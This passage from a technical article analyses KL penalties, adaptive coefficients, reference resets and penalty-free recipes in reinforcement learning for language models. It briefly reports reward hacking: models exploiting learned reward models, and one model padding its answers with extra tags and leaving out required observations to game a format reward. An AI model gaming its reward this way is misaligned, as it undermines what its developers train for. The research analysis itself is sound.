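| GRPO | 44.0 | 40.6 |
| DAPO | 57.4 | 47.4 |
| RPG, forward KL | 61.8 | 48.7 |
| RPG, reverse KL | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| RPG-REINFORCE, forward KL | 59.6 | 50.3 |
| RPG-REINFORCE, reverse KL | 57.8 | 52.1 |

Every version of RPG beat GRPO by a wide margin, but that margin doesn't isolate the effect of the missing weight, because RPG also uses techniques from DAPO, including a wider clipping range, a filter for problems that are too easy or too hard, and a penalty for overlong answers. No run changes GRPO only by adding the weight to its KL term. The comparison with DAPO is closer, and its results are mixed. Reverse KL with a differentiated weight, the version most like the corrected k3, scored below DAPO on AIME 2024. In a separate comparison with shorter responses, DAPO had the highest final score on OlympiadBench, another mathematics benchmark.

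RPG's penalty also has a different purpose from GRPO's. It measures the distance from π_old, which the program periodically replaces with the current policy, so it limits the change between replacements rather than the total change from the starting checkpoint. Just after a replacement, the two policies are identical and the penalty's gradient is zero. In these runs β was only 10⁻⁴, so one nat of divergence reduced the reward by 0.0001. Raising β to 10⁻³ lowered the scores, which suggests that the penalty had some effect, but the runs are weak evidence of how a wrongly weighted penalty to a fixed reference would behave.

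DeepSeek adopted w·k3 in GRPO for V3.2, with a separate reference model. It chose the corrected estimator partly because its gradient is unbiased, which should help training converge stably. DeepSeek's other reason is that the original k3 puts "disproportionately large, unbounded weights" on tokens that have become much less likely under the current policy than under the reference model. According to DeepSeek, the resulting noisy updates accumulate and make the model's later samples worse.

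The algebra supports the second reason. In the earlier example, where a token has probability 0.1 under the reference and 10⁻⁷ under the policy, the correction changes the multiplier on a fresh sample from about −1,000,000 to −13.8. Most of this improvement comes from differentiating the weight, which matters even when the samples are fresh. The first reason holds for next-token gradients, but not for whole responses.

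DeepSeek reports no ablation of the correction, so its effect on V3.2's training is unknown. The recipe also had other measures against stale samples. One drops a response from the reward term if its advantage is negative and the current policy gives it a much lower probability than the generator did. DeepSeek says this improved stability in some settings, and that keeping the generator's choice of subnetworks was crucial. The run's stability is therefore not evidence for the KL correction. DeepSeek also found that mathematics training did well with a weak penalty or none, in which case the correction would have little or no effect.

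Better evidence comes from experiments that did not use the correction. On fresh samples, the corrected k3 has the same gradient as k2 in the loss, so earlier comparisons of k2 with plain k3 also apply to it. Ren and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both made this comparison, but only on fresh samples. Switching from k3 to k2 removed the gradient spikes in Ren and colleagues' runs, but the two groups got conflicting results on which estimator gives better benchmark scores.

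### Asynchronous runs without the correction

*A Comedy of Estimators* used very stale samples but did not test w·k3. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They set the asynchrony level to 10, which lets generation lag about ten updates behind training. They sampled 16 responses of up to 4,096 tokens per prompt, set β to 0.005, and trained for up to 350 steps with Dr. GRPO, which leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

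| Penalty | Asynchronous training |
|---|---|
| None | Unstable |
| k1 in the reward | Stable |
| k3 in the loss | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Unstable |

None of these penalties has an unbiased gradient for whole responses when the samples are stale. Two of them still stabilised runs that failed without a penalty, so a penalty can be useful even if its gradient is biased. A plausible reason is that the bias affects the strength of these two penalties more than their direction. In the three-answer example, unweighted k3 in the loss still pushes A down and B and C up on stale samples, although it pushes A nearly three times as hard as the reverse KL would.

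## Setting the coefficient and moving the reference

The estimator, its placement and the importance weights determine which direction the penalty pushes the policy. The penalty's strength depends on the coefficient β, and its target depends on the reference model. Many programs keep β and the reference model fixed for the whole run, but either can change during training.

### A price or a budget

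With a constant β, the objective subtracts β units of reward for each nat of divergence. At the optimum, diverging further would increase the penalty by more than it increased the reward. Alternatively, the programmer chooses a target KL, and the program adjusts β until the measured KL matches it.

For a fixed task, a fixed β and a KL budget are interchangeable. The best policy within a given KL budget is also the best policy for some β, which equals the extra reward that one more nat would bring. They differ when the task changes. Suppose A is the correct answer to the three-answer prompt, with a reward of 1, and β is 0.5, so that the optimum has a KL of 0.26. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β, because the optimum depends on R and β only through the ratio R/β. The KL rises to 0.45. With a KL budget of 0.26, the program would instead raise β to 1, and the optimal policy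 would not change.

A fixed β also allows the KL to differ between prompts. At β = 0.5, the optimum has a KL of 0.26 if A is correct, 0.41 if only C is correct, and 0.006 if the reference model already answers correctly 99% of the time. A program that sets a limit on the KL usually still applies one β to the whole batch. The limit therefore applies to the average, and the KL on hard prompts can exceed it if the KL on easy prompts is low enough.

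### The controller of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training:

e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

β ← β · (1 + K·e)

With K = 0.1, β changes by at most 2% per update. At that rate, it takes about 35 updates to double and 34 to halve. The sentiment runs used two million continuations in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches, so β could change enormously over a run, but only gradually.

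This slowness can cause overshooting. The policy starts equal to the reference, so the KL is zero and β falls by 2% per update. If the KL takes 100 updates to approach the target, β drops to 13% of its initial value and needs another 100 updates to recover. Meanwhile, the KL can rise well past the target.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) tested PPO with an adaptive KL coefficient β that started at 0.05. The reward began to drop partway through training, which the paper attributes to the policy moving so far from the original that the KL term dominated the reward. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward, but at a much higher KL.

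The textbook way to enforce a budget is a Lagrange multiplier. The problem is to maximise the reward subject to KL ≤ target, and β is the multiplier on that constraint. The program alternates between improving the policy and updating β:

β ← max(0, β + c · (KL − target))

where c is a step size. Both rules accumulate past errors in β, so both settle only when the KL equals the target or the penalty has effectively vanished. But the Lagrange rule adds to β, so c has to suit the scale of the reward, while the 2019 controller multiplies β and works the same way at any scale. The Lagrange rule can also reach zero. If A is correct and the target is 0.6 nats, for instance, the reward alone never pushes the KL past 0.51. The Lagrange rule then sets β to zero, whereas the controller keeps halving it.

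### When the estimate misleads the controller

A controller adjusts β according to an estimate of the KL, so errors in the estimate become errors in β. For the early policy (0.65, 0.27, 0.08), k1 averages below zero in about a third of groups of 64 responses, and β falls by the full 2% each time. That does little harm if the true KL is below the target. A persistently negative estimate is more dangerous. In the earlier example of a generator that always picks the most likely answer, k1 is −0.405 while the true KL is 0.167. The controller would halve β every 34 updates, even if the true KL were above the target.

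The k3 estimate causes the opposite problem when a rare token appears. If the probability of answer C falls to 0.0001, one response that gives C raises the average k3 of a group of 64 by about 15, and β goes up. The clip limits the increase in β to 2%, so a single spike has little effect.

But clipping also introduces a bias. Suppose the policy is (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) and the target is its true KL of 0.234. About 53% of groups of 64 contain no C, and most of these give an estimate so low that β falls by the full 2%. Groups with several Cs give estimates far above the target but can raise β by only 2%. Averaged over all groups, β falls by about 0.23% per update, although k3 is unbiased and the KL is on target. At that rate β halves in roughly 300 updates. The policy then moves away from the reference until the increases and decreases in β balance, which happens at a true KL above the target.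 The effect nearly disappears with a batch of 1,024 responses, which contains about ten Cs.

### Six nats at different lengths

A KL target for the whole response allows less KL per token as responses get longer. A target of 6 nats allows 0.12 nats per token over 50 tokens and 0.00075 over 8,000. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 8 nats for 24 tokens, or 0.33 nats per token.

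The longer response has less freedom for some kinds of change but not others. If the policy keeps only a fraction p of what the reference would write, in the same proportions, the KL is log(1/p) at any length. Six nats is therefore enough to turn a success rate of one in 400 into certainty, even for a long chain of reasoning. But when a change of style affects every token, the KL grows with length. At 0.001 nats per token, the change adds 0.05 nats over 50 tokens and 8 nats over 8,000, which exceeds the target by itself. If responses grow longer during training, a controller with a fixed target in nats per response will raise β even though the policy has changed no more per token than before.

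A per-token target avoids this but lets the total KL grow with response length. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, sets a target of 0.15 nats per token, with an intended range of 0.10 to 0.20. That target would allow a total of 7.5 nats over 50 tokens and 1,200 nats over 8,000.

### From controllers back to constants

Adaptive coefficients were common in early RLHF. Lambert traces them to a 2017 variant of PPO that doubled or halved β to keep the KL near a target. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) still used the adaptive setting in Hugging Face's TRL library, with initial coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4. This setting evidently did not keep every run near its target, since the researchers discarded runs that ended with a KL above 20, which in their experience tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward.

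The move to constant coefficients was gradual. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, already compared constant values. Human ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. According to Lambert, TRL had an adaptive controller in version 0.11.4 but dropped it in a later rewrite, and Open Instruct now uses a constant 0.05 in the loss. Reasoning models use smaller values, such as 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and many recipes have no KL term at all. One plausible reason for the move to constants is that a right-or-wrong reward has a fixed scale, so a coefficient chosen for one run is more likely to suit the next.

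A constant coefficient still needs tuning. *PrAg-PO* (2026) trained with GRPO at β = 0.04 and found that the stronger penalty delayed the collapse of training but gave substantially lower accuracy. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trained a model on mathematics, using the model's own confidence as the reward. The size of β had only a minor effect on mathematics scores but a large one on code generation and code reasoning, which were outside the training domain. Someone who tunes β only on the training task could therefore miss most of its effect.

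*Pixelis* still adapts β, using a PID controller that responds to the current error, the sum of past errors and the latest change in the error. It first smooths the KL estimate over several batches, and it keeps β between 0.001 and 100. The paper reports that this settles faster and overshoots less than a purely proportional rule. However, its rule multiplies β at every step, so β already accumulates past errors, and the integral term accumulates them a second time. If the KL stays at 0.20 for 100 updates, that term alone raises β by 25% per update. It keeps raising β after the KL returns to the target, until the KL has been below the target long enough to cancel the accumulated sum.

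*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adjusts the coefficient according to the sign of the average reward in each batch, without using a KL target. The reward is the change in token probabilities between two versions of a teacher model. The scale of that change differs between teachers, so no single coefficient can suit every pair of teacher and student.

### Resetting the reference

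A program can also loosen the constraint by replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, which brings the KL back to zero.

DeepSeek replaced the reference on a fixed schedule when it trained R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without prior supervised fine-tuning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the replacement happened every 400 steps, or every 25 rounds of generation. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so it used 26 references in turn. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but DeepSeek reports no comparison with a fixed reference.

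With resets, as with the RPG methods' penalty towards π_old, the penalty limits only the distance covered in each period. If every period of training reached its optimum, the sequence would be

π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(R/β), π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(R/β) = π₀ · exp(2R/β)

and so on. After i periods the policy is the one that a single run would reach with a coefficient of β/i, a result that Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also give. When A is correct and β = 1, the three-answer policy goes from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) in the first period and (0.92, 0.06, 0.02) in the second. The two periods have KLs of 0.09 and 0.05, and further periods have even smaller ones, while the policy moves towards giving only A. For R1-Zero, 26 periods at 0.001 would correspond to a β of about 0.00004, although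 real training stops short of each optimum.

Resets also make accidental drift permanent. In the running example, the policy has raised the odds of B over C from three to nine, although the reward does not favor B. A penalty towards the original reference pulls the ratio back to three. If the program resets the reference at this point, the penalty holds the ratio at nine instead.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA's ProRL project, used reference resets to keep a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model improving over a long run. Training ran in eight stages with β = 0.0001 and took about 16,000 GPU hours. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the researchers reset the reference and cleared the optimiser's state. They reasoned that the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the policy updates. The final model gained 14.7% over the starting model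 on mathematics benchmarks, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

The best evidence for the resets comes from the first two stages, which had the same settings. Scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply when the first stage was extended without a reset, whereas validation scores kept improving after a reset. Several later stages also changed the training data, the reward or the number of responses per prompt, so they are weaker evidence about the resets. Every reset also cleared the optimiser state, so even the first comparison does not show whether changing the reference caused the improvement.

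It is also unclear how a KL term could dominate with such a small β. If the loss used k3, as the formula in *Scaling Up RL* indicates, the penalty's weight on any token that has become more likely is below 0.0001. Tokens that have become extremely rare could still produce large gradients, and a reset would remove these by setting every log-ratio to zero. But Liu and colleagues state that ProRL used k2, whose gradients grow much more slowly as a token becomes rarer.

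*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) trains a model to reason in a new language by gradually requiring more of that language. When the required share becomes large, the method resets the reference and applies a KL penalty. The reset keeps the penalty from pulling the model back to its old language. Performance dropped substantially when both steps were removed together, but this ablation does not separate their effects.

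### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

If resets only divided β by the number of periods, choosing a smaller β would have the same effect. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summarising Reddit posts, with a large "gold" reward model as the judge. They tuned β separately for each method on the Pythia models, searching between 0.03 and 0.10 for a fixed reference and between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the model's summary to the reference summary.

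| Model | Before RL | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

For Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the gold score achieved with resets. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that resets change the path of training as well as the strength of the penalty. In their runs, the gradient was large just after each reset and shrank once the reward levelled off. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's output. They argue that long periods between resets lead the policy to regions where small changes barely affect the reward, and that reward models are more reliable there.

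The type of penalty may also matter. The β/i rule holds for a reverse KL penalty, but these runs used TRL's standard penalty in the loss, which is k3 and has the gradient of a forward KL. With that penalty, a reset and a smaller β have different effects even at the optimum, at least for a single choice. In the earlier example, where only C earns a reward and β is 0.05, one period leaves A and B with a combined 4.5% of the probability. A second period leaves them with 0.2%, whereas a single run with β = 0.025 leaves them with 2.2%. Resets therefore weaken the main advantage of a forward KL penalty, which is that it protects answers that are losing probability.

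The benefit was also inconsistent across tasks. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resetting the reference gave win rates of 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. A fixed reference gave 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. Penalising the size of the gradient, with no KL term, gave higher win rates than both at every size, at 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%.

### A reference that follows the policy

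*EMA Policy Gradient* replaces sudden resets with an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's parameters:

θ_ref ← η · θ_ref + (1 − η) · θ

The recommended settings are η = 0.99, an update every 10 training steps, and β = 0.001. After 500 steps, the starting model still makes up about 60% of the average. In a long run, the parameters in the average are about 1,000 steps old, so this reference changes more slowly than R1-Zero's, which was never more than 400 steps old.

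The paper's analysis of training dynamics shows what happens to the limit on drift. Suppose the reward gradient g is constant, the learning rate is α, and λ measures how fast the KL grows when the parameters change in a given direction. If the program updates the average after every step, the distance between policy and reference settles at αg/((1 − η) + αβλ). The reference closes a fraction 1 − η of this distance at each step, and the policy has to move at the same speed to keep the distance constant:

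speed = αg · (1 − η)/((1 − η) + αβλ)

With a fixed reference, η is 1 and the policy eventually stops moving. For any smaller η, the policy keeps moving and the penalty only slows it down.

In math training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the moving reference raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 50.3% to 52.8%. The paper also reports training Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine, and the table gives average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets.

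| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| GRPO | 31.2 |
| GRPO with moving reference | 34.8 |
| … and top-k reverse KL | 36.4 |
| … and top-k reverse KL with extra term | 42.5 |
| … and top-k forward KL | 42.3 |

The larger gains come from top-k KL, which approximates the exact sum over the vocabulary with less computation. At each position, the program computes the KL terms exactly for the k most likely tokens (k = 32 in these runs). It then draws one token from the rest of the vocabulary and multiplies that token's log-ratio by the total probability of the rest.

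In the running example with k = 1, the exact term for A is 0.365. The program then draws B nine times out of ten, giving a total estimate of 0.245, and otherwise draws C, giving 0.135. The average is the true KL of 0.234, and the variance is 0.001, compared with 0.277 for k1.

The probabilities of all tokens add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero, but the gradients of the top k tokens alone do not. Without a correction, the penalty would also move probability from the most likely tokens to the rest. The program therefore subtracts a term whose value is zero and whose gradient cancels this effect.

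The "extra term" in the table deliberately adds the same effect back to keep the policy's choices varied. It accounts for most of the improvement in the reverse KL version, so that improvement is not evidence for a better KL estimate. The forward KL version did almost as well without the term, but it also used half the learning rate, which makes the two directions harder to compare. The forward version takes the top tokens from the reference instead of the policy, so the penalty includes tokens that are likely under the reference even if the policy has stopped sampling them.

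*EMA Policy Gradient* also argues that the penalty should apply to each token separately in the loss, ignoring the token's effect on later ones. Its evidence is that WARP, an earlier method with a moving reference and a penalty on the whole response, reached only 10.6% on the search task. That is a comparison with only one other method, and *A Comedy of Estimators* found the opposite ranking, with k1 in the reward doing better than k3 in the loss.

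### Adjusting the constraint for each example

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets β separately for each training example instead of using one value for the whole batch. It applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without generating new ones. The method estimates how the model would behave under a slightly different β without training another model. It can do this because at the optimum log(π/π_ref) equals R/β plus a constant, so dividing β by a factor multiplies the log-ratio by that factor. Computing the DPO loss already produces the outputs of both π and π_ref, so the estimate needs almost no extra computation.

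*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) varies the reference instead. The reference model makes minimal corrections to the policy's own response, and the corrected version becomes the target of the constraint. Good responses need little correction, so the constraint is weak for them and stronger for worse responses. In dialogue and code generation, policies trained this way reached substantially higher rewards and remained stable while moving far from the original model. However, the constraint may miss faults that the reference model does not detect.

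## Training with no KL penalty

Many recipes for reasoning models set the KL coefficient β to zero, so training needs neither a KL estimator nor a reference model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the projects that left out the KL loss and still got strong results. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported large improvements. The trend has continued with models that use tools. Lambert notes that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no KL penalty, and *GLM-5* (2026) removes the term "to accelerate RL improvement".

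### The case for removing it

The best-known argument for removing the KL penalty comes from *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour while keeping the rest of the model as it was. A model that learns to reason at length can end up far from where it started, so *DAPO* treats the penalty as unnecessary.

Learning to reason at length can move a policy far from the reference, but that doesn't quite show that the KL penalty should be removed. A policy can also move in ways that earn no reward, and a weak penalty may leave enough room for the useful changes. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with β = 0.001 and regular resets of the reference, and it still learned to reason at length. The case for removing the penalty is stronger when a larger penalty is included in the reward, because that penalty grows with the length of the response.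 At β = 0.04 and a KL of 0.01 nats per token, a response of 10,000 tokens loses 4 points of reward, while a correct answer earns only 1.

Proponents also argue that a program that checks answers is harder to over-optimise than a reward model. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) compared the two on an arithmetic puzzle, using PPO with β = 0. The model kept improving when the program supplied the reward. With a learned reward model, it improved for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level as it learned to produce responses that the reward model scored incorrectly. A strong KL penalty blocked learning, and a weak one did not prevent the decline.

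Models can exploit checkers too. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for answering questions about videos in a set format. The model sometimes left out the observations that the format was meant to contain. When they added a reward for length, it padded its responses with extra tags. Their default KL coefficient, β, was 0.0001, which evidently did not stop the model from exploiting the reward.

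The best β may differ between tasks partly because the tasks use different types of reward. DeepSeek reports that different domains benefited from different KL strengths when it developed V3.2, and that a weak penalty or none could improve results in domains such as mathematics. V3.2's training combined reasoning and agent tasks, which have rule-based rewards, with general tasks scored by a language model. DeepSeek gives no figures and does not say which domains needed a stronger penalty, though one would expect it to be the general tasks.

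Removing the KL penalty also saves memory and computation, because training no longer needs a frozen reference model. A reference model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, and it has to process every response. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that without the penalty there are fewer settings to tune and less code to maintain.

### DAPO's recipe

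DAPO starts from GRPO without the KL term and makes four changes. It raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. With a limit of 1.2, a token's probability can rise only from 1% to 1.2% before its gradient stops, whereas a token at 90% has no effective limit. DAPO also discards questions whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. It averages the loss over all tokens in a group, so tokens in long responses count as much as those in short ones. It also reduces the reward gradually as a response approaches the limit of 20,480 tokens.

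The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers. For each batch, they generated 16 responses to each of 512 problems and made 16 updates. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts, as they added one technique after another.

| Recipe | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| … and ignore responses cut off at the limit | 36 |
| … and higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
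| … and gradual length penalty | 41 |
| … and token-level loss | 42 |
| … and discard uniform groups (DAPO) | 50 |

DeepSeek's own run on the same base model reached 47%, with twice as many training steps.

None of these rows isolates the effect of the KL term. DAPO does not say whether the GRPO run in the first row had a penalty. If it did, the penalty was removed along with some other change, and if it did not, none of the runs had one. The score of 50% shows that a recipe without a penalty can work well, but not that removing the penalty helped.

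### Runs that isolate the penalty

Other experiments that tested the penalty directly had mixed results. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) and Hu and colleagues report better results without it, while *Echo Chamber* (2025) and *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) found almost no difference. *ReToolSQL* (2026) and Liao and colleagues report trouble without it.

| Source | Model and method | Penalty compared with none | Result |
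|---|---|---|---|
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, second training stage | k3 in the loss, β = 0.001 | Accuracy stalled with the penalty |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | KL in the loss and in the reward | Best scores and longer responses without it |
| *Echo Chamber* | 150-million-parameter models, PPO | β = 0.001 | Similar performance |
| *NebulaExp-8B* | 8B model, GRPO, 4 epochs | KL loss | Similar final score, slightly slower learning without it |
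| *ReToolSQL* | Gemma 4 E4B, database queries | β = 0.005 to step 40, 0.001 to step 80, then 0 | Accuracy levelled off early without it |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B, GRPO with LoRA | k3 in the loss, β = 0.0001 | Collapse without it |

The Skywork experiment is the clearest case against the penalty. The researchers first trained with β = 0.001, then continued from that checkpoint with either the same β or β = 0. With the penalty, the KL to the original model fell quickly toward zero and accuracy on AIME 2024 hardly improved. They therefore used β = 0 for all their released models.

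A change in the length limit might explain why the same β let the policy leave the reference in the first stage but pulled it back in the second. In Skywork's usual recipe, the model learns to write much shorter responses under an 8,000-token limit in the first stage, and the limit rises to 16,000 in the second. With the higher limit, the reward would have done less to discourage a return to the reference's longer style. The reference was also out of date by then. Resetting it to the first-stage checkpoint, as ProRL did between stages, would have removed the pull towards the original model, but the researchers did not test this.

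Hu and colleagues tried the KL penalty in both placements, but training without it gave the best average score over MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. They don't report β or the estimator for these runs, so it is unclear how strong the penalties were. Training without the KL loss also worked better in a smaller test on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model.

The similar scores in *Echo Chamber* and *NebulaExp-8B* suggest that a weak penalty often makes little difference. *GLM-5* removes the penalty to speed up learning, but removing it slightly slowed learning in the NebulaExp runs. *NebulaExp-8B* keeps the KL loss in its final recipe.

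### What "KL hurt performance" means

Most GRPO programs add the penalty to the loss as k3, without an importance weight. This term has the gradient of a next-token forward KL, and stale samples distort that gradient. The Skywork run used this uncorrected k3 at a single β, with two updates per batch, so its result does not show that a reverse KL penalty or a different β would have had the same effect. In the MATH runs in *A Comedy of Estimators*, k1 in the reward gave higher scores than k3 in the loss at the same β, so some of the harm that people attribute to "KL" may come from the choice of estimator and its placement.

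The value of β matters just as much. Liu and colleagues used β = 0.5, 500 times Skywork's value, in the comparison where a penalty cut mathematics scores by about a quarter. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared two smaller values in GRPO. Accuracy on image classification was 56.3% with β = 0.001 and 53.9% with β = 0.04. With the larger value, the model also produced long and often nonsensical responses for about 200 steps before it recovered. A penalty for diverging from a fluent model should discourage nonsense, but if the training code used the usual k3 estimator, the estimator's gradient spikes on rare tokens could explain the episode.

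To support a broader claim, an ablation would need to try several values of β for each estimator and placement, including values small enough to have no visible effect. It would also need to measure the KL the same way in every run, including those with β = 0, and plot the score against it. If all the runs fell on one curve, the penalty would matter only through the distance it allows, and the best distance could be read from the plot. If the penalised runs scored lower at the same distance, the penalty itself would be lowering the score. Repeating runs with several random seeds would show whether a collapse was due to chance, and tests outside the training domain would show how much the extra distance hurt performance there. None of the comparisons above meets all these conditions.

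### What limits drift at β = 0

A policy trained without a KL penalty can still stay fairly close to its starting point. Clipping is the most obvious restraint, but it limits only how fast the policy changes, and it has no effect when the program makes one update per batch.

The learning rate limits how fast the model can change in every run. Adam, the usual optimiser, typically changes each parameter by no more than about the learning rate in one update. At 10⁻⁶, 400 updates therefore move a parameter by at most about 0.0004. *Closing the Loop* (2026) trained models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Four of its runs at 10⁻⁶ still had a KL near 0.0002 after 94 to 421 updates, while the KL in a successful run rose from 0.013 to 0.084. But DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero used the same learning rate and changed their models substantially, so a low rate does not guarantee a small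 change in a long run or with a different model.

Sampling from the policy itself favours solutions close to the starting model, because the policy gradient can only reinforce responses that the policy already produces. *RL's Razor* found that among policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach those with a small KL divergence from the base model. According to Lambert's summary of the paper's ablation, on-policy data fully explained the difference from supervised fine-tuning.

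Training without a KL penalty can stay stable for a long time when it is on-policy, but stale samples make it less stable. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, a run with one update per batch and neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus lasted 2,700 steps and reached 69.2% on AIME 2024. With two or four updates per batch, the policy's entropy dropped to very small values within a few steps, and the final scores were worse. Entropy was measured in these runs, but the KL to the starting model was not.

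Without a KL penalty, even on-policy training does not keep the reference's proportions among equally good answers. Suppose A and B are both correct in the three-answer prompt, where the reference gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and earn the same reward. With a reverse KL penalty, however small, the optimum keeps A twice as likely as B. With β = 0, any mixture of A and B is optimal, so the final mixture depends on the path training takes. The exact policy gradient on each correct answer's logit is that answer's probability times C's probability, so A's logit grows faster. By the time C has fallen from 10% to 1%, A is about four times as likely as B.

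In the theoretical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a policy trained without KL regularisation collapses to the valid strategies that had the highest initial probability. Setting the KL coefficient β to zero is therefore different from making it extremely small, at least if training runs long enough to reach the optimum.

Without a penalty, a question contributes no gradient once all its sampled answers are right. DAPO replaces these questions with others, which speeds up learning, but updates then no longer shrink as the model solves more questions.

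The last restraint is early stopping. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training models to do tasks in a computer terminal, ran most experiments for 500 steps, tested the model every 100 steps, and reported the checkpoint that scored best on one benchmark. A collapse late in training therefore doesn't show up in the reported score. Early stopping also limits how far the model moves from its starting point, much as a KL penalty did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

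### When removal made training unstable

Liao and colleagues found that training easily collapsed without a KL penalty, and that a penalty with β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. The collapse appeared in a graph of the reward for correct formatting. They suggest that their visual task may be responsible for the collapse. Their learning rate of 10⁻⁵ was also ten times DAPO's, though higher rates are common with LoRA.

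Such a weak penalty seems unlikely to outweigh an ordinary advantage, but it may have worked in groups where every response failed in the same way. The advantages in those groups are zero, so only the KL term changes the policy. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so if this lasts for a while, even a tiny KL gradient can produce normal-sized steps back towards the reference, which would not happen with β = 0.

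In *ReToolSQL*, entropy without a penalty fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps and stayed low. With the declining β, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy kept improving even after the penalty reached zero at step 80, so a temporary penalty was enough. It may not be the only solution, because DAPO's higher clipping limit and Skywork's adaptive entropy bonus also address the loss of entropy, without a reference model.

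Training is harder to keep stable when an agent takes many actions per task. In *Tmax*, runs often collapsed after 300 training steps. Lambert, who worked on the project, says that a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses β = 0. The researchers improved stability by sampling more responses per task, matching the trainer's probabilities more closely to the generator's, and fixing the software in which the agent works. Reducing errors in that software could allow a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps to train smoothly for 1,000.

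Lambert concludes that the main danger in such runs is drift from the policy that generated the samples. In Tmax, instability grew when tasks took more than ten turns and was absent when they took fewer than five. A penalty towards the starting model limits this drift only indirectly. Tmax instead masks tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the trainer and the generator, and *GLM-5* drops those whose probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL penalty when rewards were sparse, but its penalty was towards the policy that generated the samples, so the collapse is not evidence for keeping a fixed reference.

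A KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point can help in long runs. It stabilised the asynchronous runs in *A Comedy of Estimators* and, at β = 0.04, delayed collapse in *PrAg-PO*. But a small β may not be enough. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) trained a model on the Countdown number puzzle with GRPO, one update per batch and β = 0.001, and the reward crashed to zero at around step 900. The paper attributes the crash to extreme updates caused by single samples, which a KL penalty does not prevent because it limits only the average distance from the reference model. With the paper's own method, which suppresses those updates, training was smooth without a reference model. The comparable runs without a penalty ended at step 800, so it is unclear whether the penalty delayed the crash.

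GLM-5 removes the KL term from its reasoning stage, which lets the model drift. Training on one goal after another eroded earlier skills, so to recover them, the last stage uses checkpoints from the previous stages as teachers. For each token the model writes, the advantage is log(π_teacher/π), treated as a constant when computing the gradient. Apart from clipping and masking, this gives the same gradient as k2 in the loss with the teacher as the reference model, so the last stage trains almost entirely on a KL term.

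## Whether the anchor preserves varied answers

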